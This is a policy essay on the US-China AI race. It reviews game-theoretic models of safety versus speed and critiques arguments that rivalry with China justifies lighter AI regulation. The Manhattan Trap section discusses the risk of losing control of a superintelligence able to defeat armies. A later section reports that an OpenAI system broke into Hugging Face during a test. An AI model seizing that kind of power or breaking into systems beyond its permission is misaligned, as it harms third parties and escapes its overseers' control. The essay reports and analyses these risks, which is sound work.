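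Amodei and his critics disagree about how much time is needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. An eight-month lead is too short for either, so both want the United States to seek cooperation with China, although Amodei places less weight on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a complete halt, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

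## Formal models of competition and safety

How cautious a developer can be without falling behind depends on what its rivals will do, and their choices depend in turn on what they expect from it. Game theory is the mathematics of such decisions. Researchers who apply it to AI represent two companies or countries with a few invented numbers, then work out what each side would do in its own interest. The results don't measure how dangerous the real race is, but they help to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises in the argument that rules should be loosened because China is racing.

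### Skimping on safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that many later ones extend. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
- It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s. The highest score wins.
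- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works.

Enmity is written as e. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill usually decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

If two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. If one team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(2e).

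If each team knows only its own capability c, stronger teams take more care because they will probably win anyway. The safety level is c/(1 + e).

If both teams know everything and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can overtake only by lowering its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. That is also the follower's payoff if it overtakes. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). The follower gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to complete safety if its lead is larger than e.

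Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, every extra piece of information makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know each other's capabilities skimp on safety whenever they are close. With e at 1, a leader only 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Teams that know only their own capability take big risks only when they are weak, so a reckless winner requires both teams to be weak. If µ is large, this is less common than both teams being close. The last row is an exception. With less enmity and a smaller µ, the race is safer when teams also know their rivals' capabilities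 than when they know only their own.

This is a poor argument against laws that make developers publish their safety plans, because the dangerous information in the model is about capability. The teams in the model also choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they learn to reach or police an agreement.

### Luck, and the size of the lead

In that model the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If one state's performance (its capability minus its safety level) is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

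1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. In their main example, open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains little, and openness helps because a state that discovers it is far behind competes less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union four. The example fits the model, but they chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't test the model.

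As in the earlier model, the leader takes more care when its margin is larger, which supports the case for protecting the American lead. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a democracy lowers its own safety level when it races an autocracy that cuts corners. They assume, by analogy with research on military casualties, that autocracies are less concerned about disasters.

A bigger lead can also make a disaster more likely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time and decide when to deploy a risky technology. Each state can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker but safer one, or wait. For both, a disaster is worse than losing. If enmity is moderate or the follower has little chance of winning, the follower waits, and a gap is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the follower has a real chance of winning,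 it risks a disaster to try to win, and the danger falls once it catches up. The leader may then take the same risk, to finish before the follower causes a disaster.

Safety research can even backfire in this model. In one example, the most powerful version has a disaster risk of just over 17% per attempt, and the follower does not use it. Once research lowers the risk to slightly below 17%, the follower starts using it, and the overall chance of disaster rises.

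With an American lead of three to eight months, it isn't clear whether China is far enough behind to wait or close enough to gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the idea that a follower can be dangerous, but the result came from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified game. *The IAEA Solution* proposes a bargain for such cases. The follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, though whether the bargain holds depends on the size of the gap between them.

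### One number changes the game

A simpler game shows why people who agree about the dangers can disagree about oversight. Each country either develops AI cautiously or races. America's payoff comes first in each cell and China's second:

| | China is cautious | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America is cautious | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| America races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), America gets a payoff of 10 from caution and 2 from racing if China is cautious, but 0 from caution and 1 from racing if China races. Each country does best by doing what the other does, so both being cautious is stable, and so is both racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma. These numbers assume that the paper's table lists the column player's payoff first, because the table makes sense only in that order.

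In this game, America doesn't need much trust in China for caution to be the better choice. If it thinks China will be cautious with probability p, the expected value of caution is 10p and that of racing is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Caution is better if p is more than 1/9.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 12, each country does better by racing whether the other does not race (12 against 10) or does (1 against 0). The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 1 each, although both could have had 10.

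Suppose China and America are both racing, and America passes a law that forces its developers to be cautious. In the assurance game, China's best response is to be cautious too, and America's payoff rises from 1 to 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, China keeps racing, and America's payoff falls from 1 to 0. America therefore has a reason to repeal the law only in the prisoner's dilemma, and even then an agreement that both countries could enforce would be worth far more than repeal.

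In an intermediate case, where racing alone has a payoff of 9, the game is still an assurance game, but America needs to be more than 50% sure that China will be cautious. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections can be far from perfect because mutual racing is so much worse than mutual caution. That is true with their numbers, but the trust required also depends on the payoff from racing alone.

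*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Racing is always the best choice under this formula because it has no term for disaster.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, instead let the game depend on four quantities: the gap between the two states, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build one. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. Four situations can result:

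- Safe Harmony: catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause whatever the other does.
- Trust: each state pauses if it expects the other to, as in the assurance game.
- Preemption: both race, because they fear losing more than catastrophe. The prisoner's dilemma is one example.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, and the follower races to overtake it.

In the model, a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater. Two of the seven researchers behind the model are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the model also allows for a follower that exploits a cautious leader.

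### When regulation helps a race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when rules would improve the outcome. In its model, developers either follow safety procedures or ignore them, and they tend to copy whoever earns more. Ignoring safety makes a developer s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains.

Suppose the final prize is near and much larger than everyday profits. If everyone ignores safety, they reach the prize s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. They are better off being safe if s(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently, if p > 1 − 1/s.

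To see which behaviour spreads, set the prize at 1. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one, a total of ½. An unsafe developer gets s against a safe one and s/2 against another unsafe one, but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p, so its total is 1.5s(1 − p). Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If ignoring safety makes developers 50% faster, the thresholds are 33% and 78%:

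| Risk of a setback | Better for developers overall | Behaviour that spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

The model sets such a high minimum risk for regulation, 33%, because it counts only the developers' gains and losses. If it also counted harm to the public, regulation would be worthwhile at a much lower risk. The range in which regulation helps also grows with the number of developers, since a single reckless one can win the race.

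If the prize is far off, everyday profits matter more, and safe behaviour usually spreads by itself. Heavy monitoring can then do harm by discouraging risks worth taking. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know roughly how near the prize is, but AI researchers disagree widely about this.

### Watching each other slow down

Several heads of American AI companies backed a slower pace of development in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) then examined, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without government help. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below full speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

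Racing is the only stable outcome if the risk of disaster is low, pacing is the only one if it is high, and both are stable in between, as in the assurance game. As a rough example, suppose that both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race and 10% if they keep pace with safety research. Pacing together is then better for both if racing carries a disaster risk of more than 10% a year, but it may still not be stable, because each firm could be tempted to pull ahead.

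In this arrangement, a leader that is pacing stops at a certain distance ahead of safety research and waits, while the follower continues at full speed until it catches up. This is awkward for anyone who wants to preserve the American lead. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

They also found that secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms can hide new models for a while, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information helps here because firms can react to cheating and punish it. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't react to each other, which is why the two results seem to conflict. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that, when the risk is high, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop, and that poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give up.

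### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a government project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. Katzke and Futerman accept two premises of the case for such a project for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that these premises make racing dangerous in three ways.

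If superintelligence could defeat any army and disable nuclear deterrents, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. America could avoid an attack if China didn't understand the danger, but then China wouldn't be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, but data centres of that size are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. China could also keep up by stealing the technology, and if that failed, it would have more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could also help turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war.

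The next danger is losing control. A machine that could defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it. It would have to improve very quickly to leave all its rivals behind, so its developers would have little time to learn how to control it. Finally, whoever controlled it would have as much power over Americans as over foreigners, which could end the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

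Katzke and Futerman make a good case against racing to superintelligence, but the case is narrow, since they say America can pursue a general lead in technology without such a race. They also think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI development, which looks doubtful if superintelligence emerges from the next version of a model that companies already sell.

The strongest reply is that a cautious leader may lose to a reckless rival. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. The officials also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control, so they go ahead. They would hold back if a treaty reduced the 20% to 5%, but not unilaterally.

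The same reasoning can justify looser rules. Suppose the first superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if a strictly regulated American company builds it, 15% if a lightly regulated one does, and 40% if a reckless Chinese one does. Suppose also that America has an 80% chance of being first under light rules. The total risk is then 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40%, or 20%. If strict rules cut America's chance to 60%, the total rises to 22%. If they cut it only to 75%, the total falls to 17.5%. Strict rules are safer only if they leave America's chance above about 67%.

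So the reply is sound if rules greatly reduce America's lead and Chinese developers really are much more reckless, but neither is obvious. The AI Futures Project, for example, expects Anthropic's six-week postponement to cause a setback of only days. A Chinese official who considers American companies reckless could also use the same reasoning to justify loosening China's rules. If both governments then loosen their rules, they may both take more risks without changing who is ahead.

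### Which game are China and America playing?

None of these models can establish whether the competition between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs depend on what leaders in Beijing and Washington believe about superintelligence and how much they fear each other, and it is disputed whether China's leaders are racing towards superintelligence at all. Changing one payoff in the table from 2 to 12 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and a researcher can't tell from the mathematics whether 12 is correct.

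Treating each country as a single player is also questionable, because American companies race each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with e at 1, µ at 2 and nobody knowing any capabilities, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk of disaster from zero to 60%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons developers race: impatience, disregard for the harm a disaster would do to others, and the wish to beat rivals. It also cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. If rivalry within America causes much of the corner-cutting, a rule that binds every American developer could make AI safer even if China ignores it.

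China's reaction to American restraint would be some evidence of whether the two countries are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, Chinese developers should become more cautious once they can see that American ones have, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they should continue as before. But a Chinese slowdown alone would be weak evidence of an assurance game, since Chinese developers might just have less American work to copy.

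## Policy documents: the competition argument and its critics

In some of these models, America has a reason to loosen its rules, but only if the rules slow its developers a good deal and Chinese developers are much more reckless. Since early 2025, American companies and officials have pressed a simpler version, that rivalry with China requires lighter oversight of AI in the West. They have used this competition argument against state safety laws, copyright claims, data centre bans and a federal approval system that does not yet exist.

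### What OpenAI asked for

In early 2025 the White House asked for ideas for a national AI plan and received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), warned in the company's 13 March submission that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and gave DeepSeek's R1 as evidence. He counted American state laws among China's advantages because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

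OpenAI wanted the federal government to override state laws on the safety of frontier models, and gave California's SB 1047 as an example. Under its proposal, companies that volunteered to work with the Commerce Department would be protected from such laws. OpenAI also wanted the government to protect developers' ability to train models on copyrighted works. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones couldn't, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

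SB 1047 was an odd example, because California's governor had vetoed it almost six months earlier. Lehane also counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures, but most bills never become law, and many AI bills deal with matters such as deepfakes rather than frontier models.

OpenAI didn't estimate how long any state AI law had delayed it, but it gave figures for other delays. It said that federal security approval for online software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, and that power lines can take ten years or more.

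Google made a similar request and complained of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Just Security found several common themes in submissions from companies, think tanks and others, including a federal override of state AI laws and export controls against China.

### Overriding the states

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, a principle American lawyers call preemption. OpenAI acknowledged that overriding the states' AI laws would take an act of Congress. Republicans tried to include a ten-year ban on such laws in the 2025 budget bill, DIGIT reported. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to one in July, after Senator Ted Cruz failed to win support for a compromise, according to Construction Dive.

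Three weeks later the administration tried to use federal funding to influence state AI rules instead. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit the funds if the rules might make them less effective. It also ordered a search for federal regulations that hinder AI. The plan was less hostile to regulation than its language about "red tape" suggests, because it promised not to interfere with states' "prudent laws", though it didn't explain which laws would qualify.

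President Trump went further in an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that American companies could win the race only if they were free of "cumbersome regulation". He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states with onerous ones. He singled out only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, and objected that it might force models to produce false results, not that it would slow development. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

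Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws. He told them to exempt state laws on child safety, state governments' own use of AI, and data centres, though general reforms of the permit system could still apply to data centres. Local opposition has since blocked or delayed many data centre projects, so the data centre exemption may protect the rules that hinder American developers most.

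In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). It would also require OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Illinois will require only one audit a year, starting in 2028. The draft would replace many state rules with a single federal set that is stricter on audits, so overriding state laws need not mean less oversight.

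| Text | Rules it targeted | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | State laws on frontier model safety, limits on training with copyrighted works | Voluntary cooperation with the federal government |
| Budget bill provision, dropped July 2025 | State AI laws, for ten years | Nothing |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Federal and state rules that burden AI | Nothing specific |
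| Executive order, December 2025 | "Onerous" state laws, with Colorado's as the example | A "minimally burdensome" national standard |
| House draft, June 2026 | State laws on AI development, for three years | Audits of the largest developers twice a year |

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the midterm elections, except possibly a weak measure on electricity costs. Democrats then won both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will remain, although the new Congress might add a federal standard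 and tougher oversight.

### What Washington made of Kimi K3

Within a day of Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, David Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots". He complained about bans on data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he added (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Sacks, a technology investor, had left his White House post but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers.

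Others drew different lessons from Kimi K3. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wanted Congress to investigate, and compared about $1 trillion of American AI investment with China's spending.

*White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips, using more such chips in Thailand and distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The accusations are weaker than they sound. In April, Epoch AI had described renting chips abroad as generally legal, though that does not cover buying the servers. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 on 16 July, so copying from the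 released model could have affected only the last few weeks of K3's training.

America needs more visas for foreign researchers if Khosla is right, and stricter enforcement of export controls and better protection against distillation if Kratsios is right. Neither diagnosis implies that American developers have too many safety rules.

A week after his first reaction, Sacks said that the panic over Kimi had to stop. He cited the British and American tests of K3's hacking skills and said that American models were still ahead, and further ahead if unreleased models were counted. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) also reports his conclusion that Trump's light approach to regulation was working and that America would keep winning if it avoided unnecessary rules. Sacks had now used both a shrinking lead and a secure one as reasons for light regulation. The two positions are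 compatible if light rules created the lead and stricter ones would destroy it. But then the size of the lead doesn't support the argument either way, and Sacks needs separate evidence of the rules' effects.

His own estimates don't show that state regulation slowed American AI. In January 2025 he put the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. California then passed SB 53, and in January 2026 he warned of 1,200 state AI laws "clamping down on innovation", as Fortune (2026) reported. By June 2026 he put the lead at six to nine months. By his estimates, then, the lead grew while states were regulating AI. It might have grown faster without those laws, but he gave no reason to think so.

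K3 also led to calls for more regulation. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, describes a dispute in Silicon Valley over whether America should ban Chinese open-weight models. The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026) reports that officials and members of Congress were considering bans or severe limits. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, lists three questions that K3 had made urgent, none of them about state safety laws: how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese ones at home, and how to get other countries to use American AI.

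### The argument at its strongest

A careful supporter of the competition argument would need four premises:

1. It matters for Western security that the United States, rather than China, has the most capable AI.
2. The American lead is so small that losing a few months could end it.
3. The rule in question costs American developers that much time.
4. No cheaper remedy would protect the lead equally well.

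If all four are true, the government should loosen the rule, unless the rule prevents more harm than losing the lead would cause.

Hacking is a good reason to care who leads, and K3 was well behind the best American models at it. ABC News reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that attackers could use American models such as Claude and GPT to find software flaws and turn them into weapons. Most estimates put the American lead at three to eight months, which supports the premise that it is small.

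Supporters of a federal override also point out that state legislators aren't responsible for national security, and that a Californian law that delays a frontier model delays it for the whole country. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) treats the dispute as a matter of security and economic power as well as states' rights.

The delay caused by regulation is much harder to establish, and it depends on the rule. Sacks argued in June 2026 that America could lose the race if it set up "an FDA for AI" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). With a lead of only six to nine months, he said, "every month counts". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months and an urgent one in about six. Reviews that long could erase America's entire lead in released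 models, although companies could still use unreleased ones in their own research.

Sacks therefore had a strong case against that proposal. But no American state makes developers wait for approval, and the federal scheme Trump had signed a week earlier, under which companies share certain advanced models with the government, was voluntary. An objection to ten months of review doesn't apply to a law that requires a company to report an incident within 15 days.

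### China has rules too

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, that regulation wouldn't make America lose the AI race to China. At the time, Chinese language models were well behind American ones and relied heavily on American research, and China was imposing strict rules on them. Chinese models have since come much closer, so the article's assessment of them is dated, but its argument about regulation has held up better. Chinese developers narrowed the gap while their government was checking chatbots before release, which suggests that such checks needn't slow development much.

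The best reply to the claim that China's rules cancel out America's is that China's rules mostly concern what chatbots tell the public, and exempt research. Beijing can also relax them whenever they get in the way of national goals. An American safety law could therefore slow frontier development more than a Chinese censorship law does. What a rule requires matters more than how many rules there are, so the figures of 781 bills, 1,200 laws and 50 regimes are of little help.

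### Who tells the story of the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. Governments that believe a race is under way may start one, and may dismiss careful debate about safeguards as a waste of time. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the idea of a US-China race to superintelligence had spread with little evidence that China's government was taking part.

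Many people who promote the competition argument have something to gain from it. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a government agency should license powerful models. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reports that less than two years later, the company made a submission that used China as a reason to avoid state AI laws and copyright limits. The same submission proposed coordinated bans on Huawei's chips abroad, which would mean stricter rules for OpenAI's Chinese competitors.

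People with an interest in a claim can still be right. CAISI and Epoch AI have measured the gap between American and Chinese models, and anyone with enough chips can run K3. Motives matter more where outsiders have nothing to measure, and the time lost to regulation is the best example. Developers could supply the evidence by publishing the date each model was ready, the date they released it and the reason for any wait, but so far those who complain most about delay have rarely done so.

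### What China is aiming for

Lehane wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2017 plan sets that year as a target for becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation. That target doesn't necessarily mean China is racing to build superintelligence, the race described in the most alarming versions of the argument.

The Chinese government's later policies mostly aim to get AI widely used. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that Chinese AI should be strongly oriented towards practical applications. The AI Plus programme has targets for everyday use but none for superintelligence. The government has also let local authorities and state-owned companies spread scarce chips over many computing centres, some of them half idle. It would probably have put those chips in one place if it were rushing to build the world's most powerful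 model.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government's stated goals. DeepSeek says it is pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. The Chinese government could also change its mind or keep a project secret. American security officials therefore have reason to plan for what China could do as well as for what its leaders say they want. This is the best reply to the evidence about diffusion, and it justifies watching China's large data centres closely. It is a weaker reason to drop safety rules now, because the danger has yet to appear.

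If China is trying to win through everyday use of AI, lighter rules for frontier developers may do little to help the United States compete. Even the White House thought that slow adoption was holding America back more than a lack of good models. In its plan, it blamed complex regulation, but also distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. If the government stops asking developers to test AI systems, hospitals that don't know how to check those systems still won't buy them sooner.

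### Rules that protect a lead

Safety rules can also help the leading country if they prevent theft or accidents. A stolen model can give a rival months of progress at once. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models. A law that cancelled SB 53 without replacing it would therefore remove a small safeguard against Chinese theft.

Accidents also slow development. OpenAI paused training in July 2026 after one of its systems broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, as part of its defence, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). This complicates the view that Chinese AI is purely a threat.

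Companies already have a reason to spend money on protecting their models from theft, but it is probably too weak to make a law unnecessary. A company that loses its weights to China loses some sales, but the country's loss of a strategic advantage doesn't appear in the company's accounts. A stronger objection is that the rules may require the wrong things. Companies can describe their security practices without improving them, and engineers who spend a week writing reports for three states have less time to secure servers. This is a reason to write better rules, however, and the twice-yearly audits in the House draft might qualify if the auditors test security themselves.

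### Chips, power and visas

OpenAI itself has named several other ways to protect the lead. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, it agreed that the lead depends on chips, data, talent and energy, and described state-by-state procedures as one of the biggest barriers to building energy infrastructure for AI (OpenAI, 2025). Those procedures are also regulations, but a government could simplify them without changing AI safety laws.

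Measures aimed at China could matter more than repealing a reporting rule. DeepSeek's researchers thought that ending distillation could add at least three months to the gap between America and China, whereas the AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's postponement of pretraining to cause a delay of only days. America could also admit more foreign researchers, since Chinese graduates already make up a large part of its AI workforce.

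Supporters of deregulation can reply that America could adopt all of these remedies and loosen its rules as well. That is true, and the government should repeal any rule that achieves nothing, regardless of competition with China. But if a rule prevents some harm, the other remedies let America protect its lead without accepting that harm, so rivalry does not force it to loosen the rule.

### The missile gap

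American officials have overestimated a rival before. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, US intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned for the presidency in 1960 partly on the "missile gap". By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, when the true number was four.

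The correction didn't stop the race. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union eventually built more missiles than America had. A false belief about who was ahead had helped to start programmes that continued after everyone knew it was false. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh fear something similar from talk of an AI race.

The comparison with the missile gap has limits. Americans could not test Soviet missiles, but the British and American governments tested K3 within about a week of its launch, and anyone can repeat the work because Moonshot published the weights. Estimates of China's lag in 2026 differ by several months, a much smaller difference than that between 500 missiles and four. Testing also doesn't show that the threat is imaginary, since China is only months behind, whereas the Soviet Union turned out to be far behind.

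The analogy works better for claims that nobody can test. The agencies went wrong in 1958 mainly because they guessed how fast the Soviet Union would build missiles based on how fast it could. Claims about where China will be in 2028, what its companies have not released and whether its leaders want superintelligence are guesses of the same kind.

### More rules, or an agreement

Many people who take the rivalry seriously want more rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a compulsory waiting period for new frontier models, and the House committee chairmen who investigated Chinese models want limits on their use in critical infrastructure. Even the White House called for stricter enforcement of export controls and for government tests of the national security risks of frontier models, in the same plan that attacked red tape. They all agree that leadership matters, but reject or qualify the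 conclusion that oversight must therefore be lighter.

Another remedy could be an agreement with China, which would let each country accept safeguards without fearing that the other would take advantage. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and a global framework for governing AI, and ABC News reported that Chinese leaders were still calling for such a framework in 2026. American officials had reason to be cautious. An organisation that China founds and hosts might favour Chinese standards, and Chen's warnings about AI began with threats to the Party's political security, which Western governments have no wish to protect. The American plan of 2025, published three days before Li's speech, had a chapter on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

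On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so the proposal could at least bring them into the same talks.

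Almost any government can sign a promise to keep humans in control. In 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration and went on developing AI much as before. The compact's provisions on disclosure and independent checks would be harder to agree on but more useful. Neither the US nor China has yet offered to allow such inspections, but if inspectors could see how much computing power each country was using for its largest training runs, the US government would no longer have to guess whether Chinese developers had slowed down too.
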